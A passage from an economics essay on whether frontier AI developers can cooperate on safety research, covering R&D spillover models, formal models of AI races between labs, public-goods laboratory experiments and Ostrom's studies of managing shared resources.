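| 0.2 | Together | 1.59 | 1.90 | 7.94 | 13.23 |
| 0.8 | Apart | 1.75 | 3.16 | 8.77 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | Together | 3.13 | 5.63 | 10.42 | 17.36 |
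| 1 | Apart | 1.43 | 2.86 | 8.57 | 16.33 |
| 1 | Together | 4.00 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 20.00 |

Both firms earn more by choosing together at every spillover in the table, so an outsider who sees them willing to sign a research agreement learns little about whether it will increase research. With a spillover of 0.2, the agreement lets the firms spend less on research, and they produce less and charge customers a higher price.

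Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, found that when spillovers are below a certain threshold, which is never above 20 percent, both firms would earn more if neither did any research. In the example, when β is zero, each firm earns 10.20 from competing in research and would earn 11.11 if both gave it up, but neither will give it up alone. Amir and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should be less favorable to joint research in industries with low spillovers. They also note that the incentive to cooperate disappears when the spillover is exactly one half, because neither firm's research then affects the other's profit.

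Cooperation can also change the spillover. In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) point out that more knowledge spills over between partners than between firms that don't cooperate, and that β reaches 1 in a fully integrated laboratory. If two firms with a spillover of 0.2 both share all their knowledge and set their spending together, each firm's research in the example rises from 2.63 to 4.00, even though the initial spillover was well below one half. The one-half threshold therefore applies to agreements that coordinate spending without changing the spillover.

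Pooling results without agreeing on spending reduces research, from 2.63 to 1.43 in the example, because each firm knows that its competitor will get everything it finds. Using a related model, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, also found that a venture that shares results but leaves spending to each firm slows technical improvement and raises prices compared with independent research. AI developers that agree to share safety findings, but don't commit to how much safety research each will do, may therefore do less of it. They may well like the agreement anyway, since profit in the example rises from 12.31 to 16.33.

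If the firms also agreed on output, research would rise again, to 3.78 each at a spillover of 0.8. But they would sell 8.40 units, fewer than if they had not cooperated at all. Of the arrangements d'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared, joint research with competition in the market gives customers the most output when spillovers are high.

The 1990 erratum also states that generic research at an early stage has higher spillovers than work on a particular product. Published alignment methods would therefore have a high β, and safeguards designed for one company's system a low one. If so, joint programmes would raise spending on the methods and could reduce it on the safeguards.

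The model assumes two identical firms, but frontier developers differ, so it omits both a gain from joint research and a reason to refuse it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* stresses that joint research does the most good when the partners have complementary skills. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* finds that a firm prefers to compete in research when its own spillover rate is low and its competitor's is high. Such a firm already learns a lot from its competitor and gives away little, so it would lose more than it gained from a full exchange.

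Firms can also combine joint and private research. In *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, two competitors put between 20 and 80 percent of their research into joint work, and the share rises with spillovers. What they share also makes their private research more productive. For AI developers, this has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a joint safety programme could speed up each member's private work on capabilities.

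### Safety that buyers can't see

Research is profitable in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model because it makes the product cheaper to produce. Suppose instead that research makes an AI model less likely to cause a rare disaster, and that customers can't tell a safer model from a less safe one. Research then has no effect on price, unit cost or sales. Each firm earns 11.11 from the market however much research it does, so any spending on research reduces its profit. Firms therefore do no research, whether they choose separately or together, and however high the spillover.

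For them to do any, safety has to protect their own profits. Suppose a unit of safety research by one firm reduces that firm's expected losses from accidents by *h* and the other firm's by *sh*, either because the other firm copies the method or because an accident would have damaged both. Each firm then does

- *h*/γ if they choose apart
- *h*(1 + *s*)/γ if they choose together

The threshold of one half no longer applies, and joint research raises spending whenever *s* is above zero, because unseen safety takes no customers from the other firm. With *h* = 1, γ = 2 and *s* = 0.2, each firm's research rises from 0.5 to 0.6, whereas in the original model a spillover of 0.2 led to a sharp cut. If a firm gains so many customers from a competitor's accident that *s* is negative, the two firms will agree to do less research.

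This result is more favorable to joint safety research than the original model's, but the amounts are small because *h* includes only the firm's own loss. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulators to approve frontier models before release, points out that the large-scale risks of general AI fall on whole populations, so developers don't bear most of the harm from a failure, although they collect much of the reward for success. Suppose each unit of research also spares outsiders a loss of 8. With *s* = 0.8, the firms do 0.5 units each when they work separately and 0.9 each when they work together, while the best amount for everyone is 4.9.

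Safety work can also delay a release. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories racing for commercial leadership. Each counts only its own share of the common hazard but keeps the whole gain from moving sooner. The possible delay makes unseen safety work even less attractive, because a firm loses time as well as money.

A trusted safety rating would let customers see how safe each product was. If they would pay one unit more for a product that was one unit safer, that gain in safety would affect profit in the same way as a one-unit fall in cost, and the original formulas would apply again. In the example, firms with a spillover of 0.2 would go from no safety research to 2.63 each, but they would also have a reason to agree to do only 1.59 each.

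## Models of AI firms that trade safety against speed

Safety work costs a developer money and can also delay a release. Researchers built the models in this section with AI in mind, and the models start from the choice between safety and speed.

### A race that caution can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that much later work builds on. It began as a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. The rules are simple:

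- There are *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' AIs do no harm.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

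When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

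s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, no capabilities known | Disaster risk, each team knows its own | Disaster risk, everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them (*e*) and, to the researchers' surprise, knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so a narrower lead means less safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety to improve their chance of winning.

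There are exceptions. With private knowledge, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is lower with five teams (1.3 percent) than with two (3 percent), because a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

These teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so their behavior doesn't show that developers should keep their capabilities secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms adjust their speed as they go, and secrecy does harm. If a firm's new models stay hidden until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking a pause becomes more tempting. At intermediate levels of risk, the two firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before a rival can react is short enough.

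The formula also gives a rough idea of how sharing a safety method would affect risk. If someone publishes a method that halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, the score becomes *c* − *s*/2, and repeating the calculation gives *s* = 2μ/(en). Each team gives up as much speed as before and is twice as safe. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. But a team with an enmity of 1 gains nothing when a rival's AI is safe, so it has no reason to give away a method that only its rivals would use.

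### When firms spend the savings on speed

In that example the teams kept the whole benefit of the cheaper method. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms choose their spending on performance as well, and then part of the benefit can leak away. Each player buys computing power at a price *r* and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ:

p = B·Xₚ^β  and  s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

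A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how well each kind scales. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A player wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance. In the main version, every player can cause a disaster, and avoids causing one with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and everybody loses *d* if there is one.

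*Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post on the same model, finds that when safety gets cheaper, both safety and performance rise, because the players put some of the savings into performance. In an invented example, two identical players have α = β = 1, θ = *d* = 0, A = 1 and *r* = 0.01. Each spends 5.5 units on safety and 17.9 on performance, and the chance of disaster is 28 percent. If a better method doubles A, each cuts safety spending to 4.2 and raises performance spending to 20, and the risk falls to 20 percent. The risk would have fallen to 16 percent if they had kept their spending the same, so the change in spending cancels about a third of the possible reduction.

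*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that a similar fraction of the safety gain is lost when labs speed up, using a different model in which three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The model starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and not an estimate. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements tested, speeding up cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Pooled safety research should have a similar effect to the extent that it makes each lab's safety work more productive, and on these numbers it would still be well worth having.

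The whole gain disappears only if something other than safety gets cheaper. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β, because doubling both kinds of spending multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, this factor is 0.71, so two firms end up more dangerous than before even though each has doubled its safety budget. With θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.19, and they end up safer. The model does not determine the right value of θ, which may differ between, say, blocking misuse and supervising a system that outperforms its supervisors.

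Their results on subsidies are awkward for anyone who hopes to help the careful firm win. A big enough subsidy to one player makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured player can afford to be safe. A modest subsidy to a player that is somewhat more careful than its rival often *lowers* safety, since the rival cuts corners to keep up. (They checked these claims by computer at many parameter values and did not prove them.)

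### How many firms should race?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how market structure affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

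In the model, when the industry's fixed total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom if it arrives. Olson thought small groups had a better chance of cooperating. In this model, a small group is safer even if its members never cooperate, because each has less reason to rush.

In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect achieving AGI to have negative value, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that they do so because a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

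A firm can do better by joining a race to AGI even when the expected value of winning is negative. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, doom would mean a loss of 20 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent. The expected value to the winner is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stays out while four others race still faces the risk of doom, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected loss falls to 6.8. Even if its joining raised the chance of doom to 45 percent, its expected loss would be 7.9, slightly less than if it stayed out. All five firms would prefer that nobody raced, because each would then lose nothing.

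Whether to restrict resources also depends on this cutoff in the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are fewer firms than the cutoff, it can also lower the chance of doom, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but with more firms it raises that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

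Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also see merit in a public AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed, since it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. They find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors slow down in response. They think this helps explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each of them.

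The claim about commitment probably matters most for voluntary agreements, but other models support it only partly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals may slow down or speed up after one lab holds back slightly, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In the main scenario, one lab cuts capability research almost to zero, and the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three labs follow the same rule, it falls to 6 percent, a reduction about four times as large.

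Two assumptions in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit how far its policy results can be trusted. First, Fudenberg and Koh class the model as static, meaning that firms decide only once, so it can't show a firm slowing down today because a rival would otherwise punish it tomorrow. Second, the model fixes the pool of resources, whereas a new AI company usually brings new investors and chips as well as taking some from its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives every added lab its own computing power, and the risk still rises, from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, which is some reassurance about the direction of the result. But when each added lab also brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, even though total risk rises in the cases tried.

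The critical number of firms depends on how much firms value winning and how likely they think doom is. People in the industry disagree about both by large factors, so a government can't use the model to decide whether five frontier developers are too many. The model supports consolidation only in some environments, and Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers.

### Customers, courts and regulators

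Most industries don't race to the bottom on safety, even though being early is valuable in many of them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give drug companies as an example. They think this is most likely because established industries already pay for much of the harm their failures cause, through lost sales, lawsuits and regulation. They give several reasons why these incentives may work less well for AI.

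Customers can't see how safe a model is, and outsiders bear much of the harm. The developer may also be overconfident about its model's safety, and a very large disaster could cost more than the company can pay. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail and tend to react slowly, and companies can move to another country. If progress comes in sudden leaps, customers and courts may react too late.

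Askell and colleagues don't claim that a race is certain. Firms that arrive late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that outweighs the benefit of being first, firms are under less pressure to cut corners. The paper assumes that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, though Askell and colleagues don't believe this is true, and they worry that treating companies this way could help make it true.

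They list five things that make cooperation easier. A small game from *Safety and performance with competing managers* helps to show what each means. Two firms can act safely or take a risk that triples their own payoff but has a 50 percent chance of leaving both with nothing. One firm's expected payoffs are:

| | Other firm is safe | Other firm takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| This firm is safe | 1 | 0.5 |
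| This firm takes the risk | 1.5 | 0.75 |

- High trust: each firm expects the other to be safe.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot when both are safe (each gets 1).
- Low exposure: a firm that is safe alone doesn't lose much (here it gets 0.5).
- Low advantage: a firm gains little by taking the risk when the other is safe (here 1.5 instead of 1).
- Shared downside: both lose a lot when neither is safe (each gets 0.75).

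In this game, a firm will take the risk even if it trusts its rival to be safe, because doing so raises its expected payoff by 50 percent whatever the rival does. Reducing that advantage can deter both firms. If the risk multiplied a firm's payoff by 1.9 instead of 3, taking it against a safe rival would yield an expected 0.95, compared with 1 for staying safe, so neither firm would take it. An agreement between developers therefore has to change what a defector earns, unless each firm would already choose safety if the other did.

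Askell and colleagues suggest working together on research and engineering problems, increasing outside oversight, rewarding firms for meeting safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. They also stress that firms that cooperate on safety can still compete in everything else.

### Don't firms already bear the risk?

The head of a frontier AI developer would lose the company in a catastrophe and might well die in it. This raises the question of why they need an agreement with competitors before being careful.

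The small game shows when this objection is right. If the risky action causes a disaster with probability *q* instead of one half, a firm that takes the risk multiplies its own expected payoff by 3(1 − *q*). When *q* is above 67 percent, each firm will refuse the risk on its own, so no agreement is necessary. When *q* is below 42 percent, both firms are better off when both take the risk, so they wouldn't want an agreement. An agreement helps them only when *q* is between 42 and 67 percent, where both take the risk but would be better off if neither did.

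Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in a far richer model. Safety advances at a steady speed *g*, and a firm that races advances at speed 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, there is a constant rate of disaster λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, and none otherwise. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Racing together makes profits grow faster than the risk destroys them.
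- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, steady racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.
- In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. This supports the objection, because firms that care only about profit will sometimes hold back without a treaty or a regulator, provided the danger is great enough and they can see it.

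But in the middle range, each firm will keep a safe pace if it expects the other to, and will otherwise race despite being exposed to the disaster. Trust is valuable here because the firms need a way to reach the better outcome together.

A lab that bears its own share of a disaster still bears only part of the harm it causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this with three labs. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while a common rule would accept the delay for 0.25 points. If each lab counted all of the danger that its own research creates for the industry, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if, in addition, speed no longer helped anyone win the prize. If speed no longer helped but each lab still counted only a third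 of the danger it creates, the chance would be 12 percent. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the uncounted danger accounts for more of the excess risk than competition for the prize does.

Both replies concern the firms' own interests, which differ most from everyone else's in the low-risk range. If *q* is 30 percent in the small game, both firms willingly take the risk, and there is a 51 percent chance of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh likewise count only lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered the wider losses. An agreement between firms can't fix this conflict of interests if none of them wants the agreement.

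The models mostly assume that firms know the risk, but firms' beliefs about the risk also affect whether they race. A developer that thinks safety is easy will race at a level of danger that would make its rivals stop.

### Shared danger and private danger

The models differ in whom a disaster hurts and in whose carelessness can cause one.

| Model | Whom a disaster hurts | What sets the risk |
|---|---|---|
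| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams | The winner's safety |
| Jensen and colleagues, main version | All players | Every player's safety |
| Jensen and colleagues, other version | All players | The winner's safety |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms, including any that stay out | How firms divide resources between speed and safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | How far the leader is ahead of safety |
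| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | All labs | Every lab's research speed |
| *To regulate or not* | The firm that cut corners | That firm's own conduct |

In *To regulate or not (2019)*, firms must complete a certain number of steps to win the race. A safe firm pays a cost at each step. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and moves faster, but risks a personal setback that becomes more likely the more often it breaks the rules. The model reasonably describes a developer whose buggy product hurts only its own reputation. Since a setback harms only the firm that suffers it, firms have no reason to make one another safer. Competition can still push them to take more risk than they would like, because an unsafe firm may take the prize from a safe one.

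Several conclusions depend on the danger being shared, including the conclusion that firms can end up racing for a prize worth less than nothing. In the example with five firms, if doom hurt only the firm that caused it, joining the race would be worth −0.4 and staying out would be worth 0, so no firm would join.

Whether the safety of weaker developers matters depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, the safety of a developer with no chance of winning is irrelevant. If every developer can, five that are each 98 percent safe have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, which drops to 74 percent if one of them is only 80 percent safe. Jensen and colleagues find that supporting a careful developer over one that thinks safety is trivially easy is reliably better only when the winner alone can cause a disaster.

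The models disagree about how shared safety research would affect the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, better safety research leads labs to race faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes a safe pace easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example above, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a disaster rate of 0.6, which previously allowed a race, now rules out a permanent one. The difference seems to come from whether firms can watch each other and respond. The labs in the first model fix their research shares at the start, while the firms in the second can slow down when they reach the edge of what is safe.

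Neither model includes a firm's decision about how much safety research to give away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does consider labs giving away *capability* findings. If every lab published these immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so in the model they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would also read the results. A developer would also have to give up its lead, which is much more to ask than a shared set of safety tests.

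## Laboratory games and Ostrom's field studies

The models so far mostly assume that players care only about their own payoff and work out the consequences correctly. Experimental economists have tested these assumptions by putting people, mostly students, in similar games and paying them according to the result. The players often cooperate where selfish players wouldn't, and sometimes fail to coordinate even though they would all gain from it.

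### Group size and the return to contributing

In the standard experiment, each player gets some tokens every round and divides them between a private account, which pays only its owner, and a group account, which pays every member, including those who put nothing in. The return is the amount a contributor personally gets back from each cent contributed. If the return is 0.30, a cent in the group account pays 0.30 cents to each member, or 3 cents in total in a group of ten. A selfish player contributes nothing whenever the return is below 1.

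Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 in which each member received either 0.30 or 0.75 cents for every cent contributed. People contributed more when this return was higher. At the same return, groups of ten did not free ride more than groups of four, and if anything contributed slightly more. Larger groups did free ride more when each member's return fell as the group grew. A contributed cent produces 3 cents in total both for a group of four at a return of 0.75 and for a group of ten at 0.30, but the larger group spreads that benefit over more people, which is the case Olson had in mind. The results support his view that people free ride more when their share of the benefit shrinks, but not that larger groups free ride more because of their size alone.

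Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 students in 87 new experiments. Most of the students played for extra credit in an economics course, with several days between decisions. The large groups provided the good more efficiently than the small ones. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, they did so at a return of 0.30, but group size had no significant effect at 0.75. This is possibly because, at 0.30, a contributed cent is worth 30 cents to a group of 100 but only 1.2 cents to a group of four, which therefore gains little from it.

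Published alignment methods are non-rival, so they resemble the games with a constant return, and the number of developers should matter less than what sharing costs each of them. In the five-firm example, the rent lost by sharing raises the cost of a unit from 1 to 1.6, which cuts the return per unit of cost by more than a third. The experiments suggest that such a cut would reduce contributions, even among only five firms.

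### Paying to punish

Isaac and Walker's players could respond to a free rider only by contributing less themselves. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a 1999 working paper published in a journal in 2000, Fehr and Gächter gave players a second option. Players in groups of four received 20 tokens each per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A player who kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed all of theirs earned 44.

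In one version of the game, players then saw each other's contributions and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, while others got new random members each round. Even in the groups that stayed together, players couldn't tell which member had contributed what in earlier rounds, so nobody could build a reputation.

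| Group | Punishment possible? | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant members | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Constant members | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Changing members | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing members | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the final round, 82.5 percent of the players in constant groups contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing when it wasn't. Standard theory can't easily explain this, since punishing someone in the last round costs money and can't improve anyone's later behaviour. Players still punished, most heavily those whose contributions fell furthest below the others' average. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. In a separate questionnaire, people reported strong annoyance at a hypothetical free rider and expected others to feel the same about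 them if they free rode.

In the first round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40 percent less than groups that couldn't. Groups with constant membership were ahead from the fourth round and earned about 20 percent more by the last, but groups with changing membership needed nine rounds to get ahead. An agreement between AI developers that had to work within one or two generations of models might never get past the stage where punishment lowers earnings.

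Punishment doesn't always leave players better off, even in the long run. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. So a rise in safety contributions wouldn't by itself show that penalties were worthwhile. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that punishment on its own didn't increase cooperation in a game where the benefits of the shared resource weren't proportional to contributions.

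### Talk, fines and both

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested talk and fines separately and then together. Their game resembles a fishery. Eight players could put tokens into a shared resource, whose yield per token fell as total use rose, or into a safe alternative. They had either 10 or 25 tokens each per round, and with 25 each player could do more damage. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports how much of the maximum possible return the groups earned:

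| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | none to break |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | none to break |
| Talk before each round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39% before the cost of fines | none to break |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines | not given |

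Talking helped players cooperate even though nobody enforced their promises. Players made their choices in private and afterwards learned only the group's total, so they could see that someone had cheated but not who. Scolding the unknown cheat was often enough to restore cooperation. Players kept their word less often when they had more tokens, so firms, which have much more at stake than the students in these games, may also be less likely to keep their promises.

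When players could fine each other but not talk, the yield increased, but the fines and the fees for imposing them used up the gain. Some players also took revenge on those they suspected of fining them.

The researchers then invited experienced players back to decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four of six groups agreed on a plan and a level of fines. They earned 93 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. The two groups that didn't agree earned 56 percent of the maximum, with a defection rate of 42 percent. Some of this difference may be because groups that were already cooperative were more likely to reach an agreement, and six groups is a very small sample.

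Frontier developers also differ more from one another than these players did. *Covenants before the swords* (2020) reports an experiment on groups whose members had unequal interests. Cooperation and earnings stayed well below the maximum even when members could both talk and punish each other. Groups that could punish before they could talk were less likely to reach an agreement later. Developers that begin with public accusations may therefore find it harder to agree on rules afterwards.

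### When the smallest effort counts

Talk and fines help against the temptation to cheat. Weakest-link goods pose a different problem, because each player would gladly match the others if it could be sure of them. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students choose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds, where a higher number stood for more effort. Each player's pay in dollars was

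0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. No one could gain by choosing a lower number than all the others, and everyone did best when everyone chose 7.

All seven groups failed to reach 7. In the first round, about a third of the players chose 7 and almost nobody chose 1, but by the fourth round the lowest number in every group was 1. In the last round, 72 percent of players chose 1. Fixed pairs did much better, with 12 of 14 reaching 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about what others will do, combined with gradual adjustment to what others have done.

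Group size matters in this game, though it mattered little in Isaac and Walker's experiments, because the chance that every player chooses 7 falls as the group grows. If each player independently chooses 7 with a probability of 90 percent, everyone does so 81 percent of the time in a pair, 59 percent in a group of five and 23 percent in a group of 14. Five developers are therefore closer to the pairs than to the groups that failed, but not by a safe margin. The players also had no reason to want the others to fail, whereas a developer that breaks a pause can take a competitor's customers.

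An entry fee may help groups coordinate. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned places in a related game, in which pay depended on the middle choice instead of the lowest. Players who bid high showed that they expected the group to do well, and the groups then settled on the best outcome. A costly condition for joining a safety club could send a similar signal, but it would also keep some developers out.

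### Joint research and higher prices

The players in these games didn't sell anything to customers, but those in economist Sigrid Suetens's experiments acted as pairs of firms that first choose how much to spend on research and then compete on price, much as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Her thesis, *R&D cooperation and strategic decision making in oligopoly*, distinguishes explicit cooperation, in which the firms sign a contract, from implicit cooperation, in which they behave as if they had signed one. Players cooperated implicitly more often when spillovers were high than when there were none. This fits the model, in which high spillovers make each firm's research useful to the other. Spillovers didn't affect how often players cooperated explicitly, which also fits, since in the model both firms profit from a research agreement at almost any level of spillover.

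Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, let pairs of firms in some sessions sign binding contracts on research, but not on price. Price collusion was significantly higher in periods when they had a research contract than in periods when they didn't, or in sessions where contracts weren't available. Pairs chose when to sign, so part of the effect may come from pairs that were already getting on well.

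If the effect is real, it undermines one of the more hopeful results about joint research, since customers in the earlier example gained from it only while the firms still competed in the market. A safety project wouldn't necessarily cut production costs as research did in that example, but it would still give competitors practice in trusting each other. (What the law makes of this is a separate matter.)

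### Villages that lasted and one that didn't

Ostrom spent most of her career studying people who had more at stake than the pay from a laboratory experiment. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared field studies of pastures, forests, irrigation systems, fisheries and groundwater to learn why some groups had managed a shared resource for centuries without privatising it or handing it over to the state, while others had ruined theirs or fought over it.

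One of Ostrom's successful cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Families owned their fields and hay meadows privately but grazed their cows on a common summer pasture. In 1483 the villagers signed an agreement on how to run the common land. A rule from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows up the mountain as it could feed through the winter on its own hay, which limited the herd without anyone having to estimate how much grass there was. All the cows went up together, so counting them was easy, and the count also determined each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official could fine families that sent too many cows, and kept half of each fine. Outsiders who bought land in the village didn't get grazing rights with it.

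Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, shows how a fair rule for taking turns can fail without an enforced limit on how many can join. Its fishermen caught fish with huge nets that they hauled in from the beach, which had room for only one or two nets at a time. They took turns in a fixed order, so every net got its share of the good days. But villagers could add new nets, and when fish prices rose they built many more than the beach could usefully hold. Each net then got fewer turns, and income per net fell. The government had a rule to limit the number of nets, but political pressure kept officials from enforcing it.

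### Eight design principles

From the long-lasting cases, Ostrom drew eight principles:

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. **Rules that fit.** Limits on use suit local conditions, and those who take more contribute more to the upkeep.
3. **A say for users.** Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
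5. **Graduated penalties.** A first offence costs little, while serious or repeated offences cost more.
6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Users and officials can get a quick local hearing.
7. **Freedom to organise.** Outside authorities accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Layers.** When the resource belongs to a larger system, small organisations sit inside larger ones.

Ostrom's principles describe what successful groups had in common, but she didn't claim that any group could succeed by copying them. Törbel fits most of them closely. Mawelle had a fair system of turns but lacked effective boundaries and support from higher authorities.

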